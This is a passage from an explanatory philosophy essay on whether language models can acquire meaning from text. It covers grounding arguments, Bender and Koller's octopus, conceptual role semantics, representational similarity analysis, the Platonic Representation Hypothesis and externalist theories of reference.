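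To explain its success, Harnad offers six hunches about what he calls benign "biases", which are constraints in language itself that start to help a model when it has enough text:

- People who wrote the text had grounded their words directly, and verbal descriptions carry over some of the results.
- Definitions are circular, so the words in them constrain one another.
- Producing language and comprehending it mirror each other.
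- Sentences in very large numbers may partly resemble what they describe, even though individual words do not.
- Neural networks that learn categories develop something like human categorical perception, in which members of one category seem more alike and members of different categories less alike.
- There may be laws of thought that shape all language, a conjecture he takes from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

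These suggestions show how a system could perform well without understanding, but not that this is what happens. Some could equally support the other side. If enormous numbers of sentences together resemble the world, text contains information about the world's structure, and a model that extracts this information has learned more than which words go together. Harnad would still say that the model cannot connect this structure to actual cats. He also holds that understanding feels like something, a separate requirement that even a robot passing T3 might not meet.

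### An octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, directed the argument at language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the purposes people use the expressions to convey. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. To understand e is to recover i. Intents concern something outside language, such as an actual window when someone says "Open the window!", although this can also be a bank account or an imaginary world.

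Bender and Koller distinguish a speaker's intent from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same in every context. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", he wants her to put her hand inside her coat. She has to work this out from the conventional meaning of his words and from the situation. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form can learn neither kind of meaning.

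In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

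Small talk goes well because its purpose is mainly social and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what A means and can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that O understood none of the messages. O's replies made sense only because A assumed a person had written them and worked out what such a person would have meant.

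They also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to execute one. They cite studies in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a label when they and the speaker were attending to the same object, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but they can't show what another kind of learner could do with trillions of tokens.

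When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the bear emergency, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models produce sensible practical advice for many requests of this kind. This counts against the prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller explicitly say that the amount of form is irrelevant, so they cannot defend the prediction by pointing out that O had overheard only two people, while today's models were also trained on survival guides.

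Bender and Koller have a better reply. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form, and current assistants learn from human ratings and often from images. A good answer from such an assistant is therefore not a clean test of their claim. But this reply doesn't successfully defend their prediction if Schüle is right that tuning to human preferences adds little to a model's semantic abilities.

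Their reason for the prediction also has a gap, because it treats memorising as the only alternative to understanding. They argue that people constantly want to say new things, so without meaning O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system could also learn general patterns that work for new messages, and whether such patterns would amount to understanding is part of the dispute.

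The claim of principle does not depend on the prediction. If meaning is a relation to intents about things outside language, and O has no access to those things, then O lacks meaning even if its advice about the bear is excellent. But then O's failure to help A is not evidence for the conclusion. Bender and Koller respond similarly to models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They write that if these models became as accurate as other translation systems, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. By the same reasoning, nothing an AGI did could be evidence against their view, and the argument would depend entirely on their definition of meaning and on whether form contains too little information about it.

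### What true assertions reveal

Text contains more clues about meaning than the octopus story suggests. The Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers check that their code works. A programmer might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers expect their assertions to pass, so the text shows which expressions have the same value. Ordinary sentences can do this too, as in "This cat is the cat Mary owns." Bender and Koller reply that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests already has partial grounding.

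Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, analyzed mathematically how much assertions could reveal about meaning. They imagine a learner that can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always receives a true answer. After a finite number of queries, it must assign each expression a representation. A separate procedure must then determine from two representations, without further queries, whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur. If the procedure is always correct, the learner has emulated the meanings of the language.

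The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, a property Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value, so "2+2" and "1+3" get the same label. But the labels only sort expressions into groups and don't identify any group as the number four. The authors accept that an ungrounded system cannot have meaning if meaning requires identifying objects in the real world. They ask whether such a system can reproduce the relations between meanings.

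The learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. The paper constructs a family of small programming languages, each with its own hidden number M. A program prints whether some visible number n is less than M, and the learner has to determine when this comparison has the same value as the expression "True". If M is infinite, it always does. Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and is told each time that the two values are the same. M might be infinite, but it might also be 1,001, in which case the comparison becomes false at n = 1,001. Asking about more numbers doesn't help, because M could still be just above the largest one tried. Anyone who knew M could evaluate every program easily.

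Wittgenstein's example of the pupil raises the same difficulty, because any finite list of the pupil's answers fits several rules that diverge later. A person who knew only the programs' outputs could not work out M for certain either. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people have an ability that text-trained systems lack, unless people have some other source of information about M.

The result also depends on requiring the learner to be right in every context, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M closely enough by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, this takes about 20 questions. Their model also makes the value of an expression depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of an English sentence often depends on the world. They expect this to make English harder to learn, but say they prove nothing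 about natural languages.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea by training two standard kinds of language model only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language. The models learned to compare and evaluate the expressions consistently, but had difficulty when the researchers removed only the transparency. The theorems and this experiment count against the claim that form carries no information about meaning. They also show that in some languages assertions leave part of the meaning undetermined.

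### Meaning or its statistical traces

*Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) argues that language models reproduce regular patterns in which words occur together without being sensitive to the meanings behind them, a view Titus calls the Statistical Hypothesis. The patterns exist because people use words meaningfully. On this view, a model is like a student who always chooses the longest answer on a multiple-choice exam. She may do well if examiners tend to word the correct answers more carefully, but she doesn't choose those answers because they are correct.

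Titus's argument rests on what she calls the Functioning Criterion, which says that a system understands only if the semantic relations among its internal states, such as one following from another or being about the same thing, causally explain how it works and what it does. She takes no position on whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body. She allows that formal properties, such as patterns of activation, may ultimately drive everything the system does. But to meet the criterion, the best explanation of the system's behaviour must refer to what its states mean, and not only to something else, such as how often words occur near each other.

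Word2vec illustrates her concern. "Policeman" and "man" can both come before "found the suspect", so training makes their vectors similar. This similarity reflects where the words occur, not necessarily what they mean.

Titus considers three defences of the claim that the models understand meaning. The first is that understanding best explains their performance. She answers that training optimises them to predict from statistics of occurrence, which makes the statistical explanation more plausible. The second, the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, is that sensitivity to these statistics is sensitivity to meaning. She thinks this would imply that people are badly mistaken about their own understanding. The third, which she finds most interesting, comes from the linguist Christopher Potts, who suggests that models may have become sensitive to meaning because this helps them predict.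 Researchers can investigate this by analysing how a model's internal states cause its answers. Titus considers the approach promising but did not find strong evidence in a study of the language model BERT, and she doubts that ChatGPT's fine-tuning changed the situation.

The criterion is more useful than the Chinese Room for judging an AGI, because evidence about the AGI's internal workings could show that it meets the criterion. Titus's case against the models is less secure than the criterion. As in the reply to Vannacci, the training objective alone does not show what a model has learned. To predict the next word of a story about a lost key, a model might use shallow word patterns, or it might keep track of where the key is. If it tracks the key, what its states represent helps explain its prediction, even though developers rewarded it only for predicting tokens. The Statistical Hypothesis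 also describes current training less well than training in 2023, because developers now reward models for writing code that works, in addition to predicting likely text.

### Getting around the grounding problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain the success of ungrounded models differently. They argue that the models use content that people have already grounded, and so circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. For example, someone who has seen snow writes that it is white, and a model can then produce the sentence without any contact with snow.

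The authors set this out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. On the human route, a person with a question consults human-written content and interprets it as claims about the world. On the other route, the person writes a prompt, the model turns it into an output, and the person interprets the output. For a question h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that an idealised person could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the user draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

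P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that every claim on the model's route is also available on the human one. A hallucination is a claim that falls outside the human set. By this definition a lucky true guess can be a hallucination, and a false claim that the reliable content supports is not one.

People also have an arrow, standing for experience, that runs directly from their situation to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent competence derives from human experience and practices. The mathematics makes this position precise but does not prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose to leave the experience arrow off the model's route and to have the user interpret the output. Someone who thinks a camera gives a model its own access to the world, or that a model can interpret its own output, would draw the diagram differently.

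People also rely on grounding that others have done. Most people who talk about quarks have never observed one in a laboratory, but their words still refer to quarks. Defenders of inherited reference argue that a model's words could refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. On Harnad's account, the two cases still differ because a person's borrowed words ultimately rest on words she has grounded herself, and a model trained only on text has no such words.

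## The view that meaning lies in relations among concepts

According to conceptual role semantics, meaning does not always depend on grounding. On this theory, a concept gets its content from its role in a thinker's reasoning: what leads her to apply it, what she concludes from it and how it bears on her other concepts. A person has the concept of a kitten partly because she expects a kitten to grow into a cat. If a machine's internal states were connected in the same way, they would have the same content. A model could then learn meaning from text alone, even if it had grounded no words for itself, because people's writing shows how they connect their concepts.

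*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) places the theory in a wider family of views, according to which phrases refer to the world as speakers conceive it, not to the world directly. Such views make it easier to credit a language model with meaning. But they usually assume that speakers are conscious of their internal picture of the world, so the meaning of a model's words would need some other basis.

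### Concepts that refer to nothing

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses the theory to answer Bender and Koller's example of the octopus, which does not know what "coconut" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that this shows a lack of meaning only if reference determines meaning, which Bender and Koller assume without showing it. People understand "justice" and "wit", although nobody can point to what these words refer to. They can imagine an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist, and discuss perpetual motion machines, which are impossible. They can also work out where a king of San Francisco would probably live, although the city has no king.

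These examples show that an expression can have meaning without referring to anything, but not that a whole language could. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to someone who understands "aphid" and "accordion", and both words refer to things. Harnad can accept such examples, since he holds that people learn many words from descriptions made up of grounded words. "Justice" is harder for him to explain, although children also learn about justice from things that happen to them, such as getting the smallest piece of cake.

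Postage stamps are a harder case for a view based on reference, because they are ordinary physical objects. Most are small pieces of paper, but people would also recognise a stamp made of clear glass, a stamp larger than a house for an enormous parcel, or a pheromone that intelligent ants used for the same purpose. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so understanding "postage stamp" cannot mean knowing a list of the things it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a stamp is, very roughly, something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. When credit cards were introduced, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with them. On this account, a person works out what the word refers to from its conceptual role.

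Piantadosi and Hill also borrow an example from Ned Block, the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them. Similarly, "water" had a meaning before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery added to that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. On this view, the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller would answer that the octopus lacks the essential part. The stamp example does not refute them, because the people who recognise strange new stamps have handled letters and money.

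The theory must also explain how a model could learn conceptual roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill point out that human thinking produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer the thinking from it, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result showing that, in some systems with many changing quantities, a record of one quantity over time is enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Text may be a similarly partial record of thought. They use the result mainly to show that nobody can tell by intuition how much a learner could recover from text. Merrill and colleagues' theorem describes cases in which a learner could not recover everything.

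If the theory is right, whether a model has meaning depends on how its internal states relate to one another. As with Titus's criterion, researchers have to examine those states to find out.

### Concepts as regions in a learned space

From about 1986, the philosopher Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks. In his theory, state-space semantics, a concept is a region in a space that a network learns. Suppose one layer of a network has three artificial neurons, each with an activity between 0 and 1. Each pattern of activity, such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), is then a point in a three-dimensional space. Real layers have many more neurons and therefore many more dimensions. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until similar inputs produce nearby points.

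One of Churchland's favourite examples is a network that recognises faces. Stein's *The View from Vector Space* (2014) describes how the network learns to distinguish faces from other things and male faces from female ones, and to recognise named people in different photographs. In the resulting space, according to Matthew Brown's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), male and female faces occupy different regions, with exaggerated faces at the extremes and ambiguous ones near the border. Churchland regarded such a space as a map of similarities and differences, and thinking as the transformation of one vector into another. He saw even inference to a likely conclusion as an extension of what the network does when it places a blurred photograph in the right region.

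If we replace faces with words, this is very close to the claim that embeddings carry meaning. Brown argues that Churchland's account applies to current language models with only minor changes. Text has patterns, so a model trained on it will form maps of those patterns, and if text contains human knowledge, the maps will contain some of it too. But the networks Churchland discussed usually received images or sounds, and he described the brain's maps as the upper rungs of ladders whose bottom rungs are sensory neurons. A model trained only on text lacks those bottom rungs. Brown accepts that such a model's knowledge of the world is second-hand and comes through language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor way to represent things.

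### The objection that different minds would share no concepts

*All at Sea in Semantic Space*, by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (1999), objects that a position in a space means something only relative to that space's dimensions. Suppose two people have the same beliefs about Nebraska, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara. The distance between their concepts of Nebraska is therefore undefined, like the distance between the points (2, 5) and (2, 5, 7). Since no two people share all their beliefs, it would make no sense under the theory to say that two people have the same concept, or even similar ones.

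Ignoring the extra dimensions does not help. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on every dimension they have in common, but it would be strange to conclude that they have the same concept of a rock.

Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. If the concept of an apple gets part of its content from its position on a redness dimension, that dimension cannot get its content from its relation to apples without circularity. As they read him, Churchland came to explain the dimension's content by its causal relations to red things. They replied that if causal relations are enough to give the redness dimension its content, they might be enough for the concept of a dog too, and positions in the space would then be unnecessary.

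Churchland thought that the cognitive scientists Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had answered the objection about different spaces with their method for comparing networks that have different numbers of neurons. Fodor and Lepore were unconvinced, because the dimensions in that work stand for neurons and those in their objection stand for beliefs. Finding that two brains have similar patterns of activity is not enough to show that the patterns mean the same thing.

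### Comparing relations instead of coordinates

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a better answer for language models. The columns of a count model are only counts, and a single dimension of a learned embedding usually has no clear interpretation. So these models have no special set of basic meanings to explain, unlike the spaces Fodor and Lepore imagined, whose dimensions have meanings of their own, such as blueness. Grindrod and colleagues locate a word's meaning in its relations to other words, which researchers can compare even across spaces with different numbers of dimensions. If a word keeps its hundred nearest neighbours from one space to another, that is a reason to think both spaces represent it similarly.

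They illustrate this with a model built from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*. Its nearest neighbours for "know" include "understand", "see", "think" and "feel". They also examine how such relations shift as the amount of text grows, and argue that the words people use most often and most consistently are the most stable. Two speakers with different vocabularies could therefore agree closely on common words.

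In the Nebraska example, we can compare how each person relates Nebraska to Kansas, Iowa and farming, and the missing belief about Guadalajara makes only a small difference. Someone who thinks rocks are alive will place them closer to animals than other people do, so we can also detect the unusual concept by comparison. This answers the objection that different spaces cannot be compared.

Fodor and Lepore's other complaint, that similarity of meaning is not enough, is harder to answer. A deathbed coma is similar to death, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A full account of conceptual role could capture the difference, because people infer that someone who is dead will not recover. A list of similarities alone cannot. "Hot" and "cold" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors may be close together, even though nothing hot is cold. In *Why concepts are (probably)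 vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) accordingly hold that a concept's role includes both its vector's distances and angles to other vectors and what a system's computations do with that vector. Comparisons of similarity test only part of conceptual role semantics, though it is the part researchers can measure most easily.

The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which has two steps (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*). Researchers first measure the similarity of every pair of items within each system. They then check whether the two sets of similarities agree, often by correlating their rank orders. Suppose a text model and an image model give these scores for dogs, cats and cars.

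| Pair | Text space | Image space |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| dog and car | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| cat and car | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The numbers differ, and the vectors behind them may have different lengths, but both models rank the pairs in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs of items and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. All the differences here are zero, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value.

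The same calculation can match unlabeled items to words. Suppose someone removes the labels from the image space and tries all six ways of matching its three items to the words. The scores below are listed in the order of the text pairs, so a matching preserves the ranking only if its scores go from highest to lowest.

| "dog", "cat" and "car" matched with the images of | Image scores | ρ |
|---|---|---|
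| dog, cat, car | 0.7, 0.3, 0.15 | 1 |
| cat, dog, car | 0.7, 0.15, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| dog, car, cat | 0.3, 0.7, 0.15 | 0.5 |
| cat, car, dog | 0.15, 0.7, 0.3 | −0.5 |
| car, dog, cat | 0.3, 0.15, 0.7 | −0.5 |
| car, cat, dog | 0.15, 0.3, 0.7 | −1 |

Only the correct matching preserves the order, and the program didn't need labels for the images. With three items this is weak evidence, since a random matching would succeed one time in six. Ten items have 45 similarities and 3,628,800 possible matchings, so a good fit is much less likely to be due to chance.

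### When a swap changes nothing

Now suppose dogs and cats are equally similar to cars, with both scores at 0.2 in the text space and 0.3 in the image space. Swapping dog and cat then leaves every similarity unchanged. Two matchings fit perfectly, and the pattern doesn't determine which is right. If a concept's meaning were just its position in this pattern, nothing would make one of the two states the concept of a dog and the other the concept of a cat.

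More relations can remove the ambiguity. Barking has more to do with dogs than with cats, so adding it to the pattern distinguishes the two. Piantadosi and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. A computer can store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, with ½ as (1, 2) and ⅓ as (1, 3), although nothing in the pair itself makes the first number the numerator. To multiply the two fractions, the computer multiplies the first numbers together and the second numbers together, which gives (1, 6), or ⅙. Someone who read every pair upside down would see 2 times 3 giving 6, which is also correct, so multiplication alone cannot determine which number is the numerator. Adding the same fractions can, because the rule for addition gives (5, 6). That is correct if read as ⅚, but on the upside-down reading 2 plus 3 would equal 6/5.

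Human concepts have so many relations that exact swaps are probably rare, but small differences are easy to miss when the data are noisy. Ramidi and Scharp report a 2023 study by Kaarina Aho and co-workers that gave a simulated learner almost exactly this problem. The learner already knew which images went with some words. It then saw two new words and two new images, and chose the matching that best fitted their similarities to the concepts it knew. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83.

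A deeper objection remains even if only one matching fits. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like, because we are free to choose which relations to consider. For example, we could count a coin and a key as the closest pair, the coin and a spoon as the next closest, and the key and spoon as the furthest apart. The three objects would then have the same structure as dog, cat and car in both models. So we can learn almost nothing about what embeddings represent from the fact that they share a structure with something in the world. To rule out the coin, key and spoon, we have to insist on a particular relation, such as the real resemblance between animals, and the embeddings do not determine which relation that is.

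Matching text to images does not avoid the problem. It connects the vector for the word "dog" to the vector for pictures of dogs, but we still have to explain what the second vector is about. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the octopus could use a camera, compute vectors for its pictures and look for a mapping between them and the islanders' words, until it knew what "coconut" referred to. As they say, this works only if the octopus already knows what one set of vectors refers to. Structure can extend reference from some concepts to others, but it cannot provide the initial references. A few of these may be enough. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to align their structure with the real one.

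*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and, on dark nights, also to foxes. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent anything that is a dog or a fox in the dark. Measuring how closely the state varies with another system's states doesn't show which is the case, because those states could be ambiguous in the same way. The paper recommends also examining how systems use their representations in tasks.

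### Whether separately trained models converge

If different models arrived at the same structure independently, that would suggest that the structure comes from what they learned about, not from accidents of their design. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, texts and images are the shadows, and the models are supposedly learning about the things that cast them.

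Ramidi and Scharp explain the mathematical argument for the hypothesis. It treats the world as a series of events and measures how strongly any two kinds of event, a and b, go together:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The denominator is how often the two would occur together by chance. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of 8 is about 2.08. If every kind of event had exactly one word and exactly one kind of image, and texts and images recorded every event, both would give the same table of values. Some training methods push the similarities between vectors towards these values, so with unlimited data, a text model and an image model trained this way would learn the same space, apart from a rotation.

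Real texts and images do not meet this assumption. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph doesn't show what someone promised last week. Ramidi and Scharp add that many texts and images do not record observations at all. The argument therefore explains how representations could converge, but only experiments can show how much they do. Huh and his co-authors also gave informal reasons to expect more convergence over time. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find those that work for many, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

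Ramidi and Scharp summarise two results from 2025 which show that separately trained models share enough structure to be useful. In one, Rishi Jha and co-workers built vec2vec, a program that translates one text model's embeddings into another's. It had no examples of the same text in both spaces and no access to the first model, but its translations reached cosine similarities of up to about 0.92 with the correct vectors. Because both spaces came from text, this is evidence that models represent language similarly, but not that they can learn about the world from text alone.

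Dominik Schnaus and co-workers matched images with words using only the similarities within each space, with no paired examples. In a small test with ten classes, they checked every possible matching, as in the example with dogs, cats and cars, and got up to 100% right. They used a faster method to label the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and it was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The similarities clearly contain information about which images go with which words, but the method still mislabelled nearly half the photographs with only ten classes to choose from.

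The claim that models become more alike as they improve has needed more correction. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is that vectors with many dimensions produce a substantial score when the sample of items is small, even if the vectors are unrelated. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 scores will be high partly by luck.

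Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong texts, recalculate the highest score and repeat this many times to find out what chance produces. They then set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and convert the observed score s into

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

when the highest possible score is 1. If the threshold is 0.4, for example, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.4 becomes zero.

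They repeated the 2024 comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 afterwards, when they no longer rose systematically with the size of the model. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces. Chance would give an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1%. The correlation between this measure and capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were.

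Gröger and colleagues say that their result "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis, since spaces with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. But spaces can have the same neighbours without having the same overall geometry, so the remaining claim is considerably weaker. That claim fits Grindrod and colleagues' account, which already relied on nearest neighbours. The language models tested came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are much less capable than today's best models, so the trend may not continue in newer ones.

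Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is not only between local and global agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to.

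More similarity isn't always an improvement either. Ramidi and Scharp cite a 2025 study by Megan Tjandrasuwita and co-workers, which found that the link between similarity and performance weakened or reversed in tasks where each kind of data contains information that the others lack. In sarcasm, for instance, a speaker's tone can change what her words convey, and a model that forced its representation of the sound to match its representation of the words would lose that clue.

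### Shared structure without Platonic reality

Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained embeddings share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. They separate several claims that Huh and his co-authors combined. Embeddings might share a structure without becoming more alike, and the structure might be accurate without representing reality at its most fundamental level. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the shared structure. Their claim that embeddings share an underlying geometry is stronger than a claim of agreement about neighbours, so it goes beyond what Gröger and colleagues' corrected results support. Their criticism of the Platonic explanation doesn't depend on this stronger claim.

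Their clearest counterexample is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for dragons have similar positions in their respective spaces, close to the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons have a similar position among pictures. These structures match even though dragons don't exist. Other words describe real things partly from a human point of view. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. The structures of text and images could match on what people call hot without revealing anything fundamental about the water.

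Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to human experience. People encounter mountains, trails and tents together, so they write about them and photograph them together, and embeddings of the texts and photographs pick up the same pattern. The equipment that collects the data also suits human senses. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths people can see, image files discard details people rarely notice, and sound recordings cover the range people can hear. All the data come from one species on one planet, and Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the embeddings of an alien species with different senses might not align with ours at all. They propose testing the idea with animals or in simulated worlds whose true structure researchers know.

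This limitation is partly an advantage for an AGI that is supposed to grasp meaning as humans do. Its concepts need to resemble human ones, even if aliens wouldn't share them, and they are more likely to do so if its training data already reflect how people see and divide up the world. But because people selected and produced both the text and the images, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a model has learned about the world itself.

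Ramidi and Scharp also think their explanation could solve the symbol grounding problem. They propose that a language model's words have meaning because they occur in the right patterns and because things in the world caused those patterns in the right way, through the people who experienced them. The causal condition rules out Newman's coin, key and spoon, which had no part in producing the text. Comparing embeddings cannot show whether a model meets this condition, since two models could have exactly the same internal relations but different causal histories.

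## The view that history and function fix what words refer to

Ramidi and Scharp's condition about causes belongs to externalism, an older view that what a word or thought means depends partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker's head. If externalism is right, an AGI might be able to refer to things it could not recognise, since people often do this.

### Water, elms and arthritis

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he called XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about what they drink and draw the same conclusions from them. Even so, her word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's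 refers to XYZ. When chemists later found out that water is H₂O, they discovered something about the stuff people had been talking about all along, without giving the word a new meaning.

The two women's words have the same conceptual role but different reference, so role alone does not settle reference. Suppose writers on the two planets had produced exactly the same texts, and developers on each planet trained a language model on them in exactly the same way. The two models would have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. An externalist would say that if the models' words referred to anything, "water" would still refer to H₂O in one model and to XYZ in the other.

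Putnam's other example is about the many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech and know only that both are trees. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches and not to elms. Putnam explained this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, who can tell the trees apart.

In 1979 another philosopher, Tyler Burge, extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, even though he partly misunderstood what arthritis is. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments,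 including the one in his thigh. In that community his belief would have been true, and it would not have been about arthritis.

### Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. In one of their examples, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In another, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence, which he got from a very short article. The ants' trail is not about anyone, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

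Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because of its history, which runs back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano. The word "Peano" may have the same history in a model trained on that article. The model's input is form that people have already used to refer, rather than bare form, and that history helps determine what the word refers to whether or not the model has access to it.

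This view is a good answer to the argument that form cannot determine reference. It is a weaker answer to Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and what they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they themselves ask only whether the words stand in that relation. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because the octopus got the word from islanders who use it that way, but the octopus would still be unable to pick one out.

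Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Their argument requires the model to belong to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. Perhaps membership requires drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". That should be comparatively easy for models, because it only involves relations between words.

Perhaps a speaker must intend to use a word as others in her community do, which is a harder requirement to meet. Mandelkern and Linzen find this plausible if the intention can be implicit, since a small child can talk about elephants without having any thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention, which might depend on consciousness, on goals of its own or on some way of representing itself. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models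 lack the necessary attitudes. It reasons that an expression can usually mean several things, so only the speaker's intentions determine which one it means on a given occasion.

The model's vectors in context could help determine which sense of an ambiguous word applies, because they already distinguish a bank that holds money from the bank of a river. This does not settle whether such a vector amounts to an intention, but the ambiguity of words alone does not show that a model's words mean nothing.

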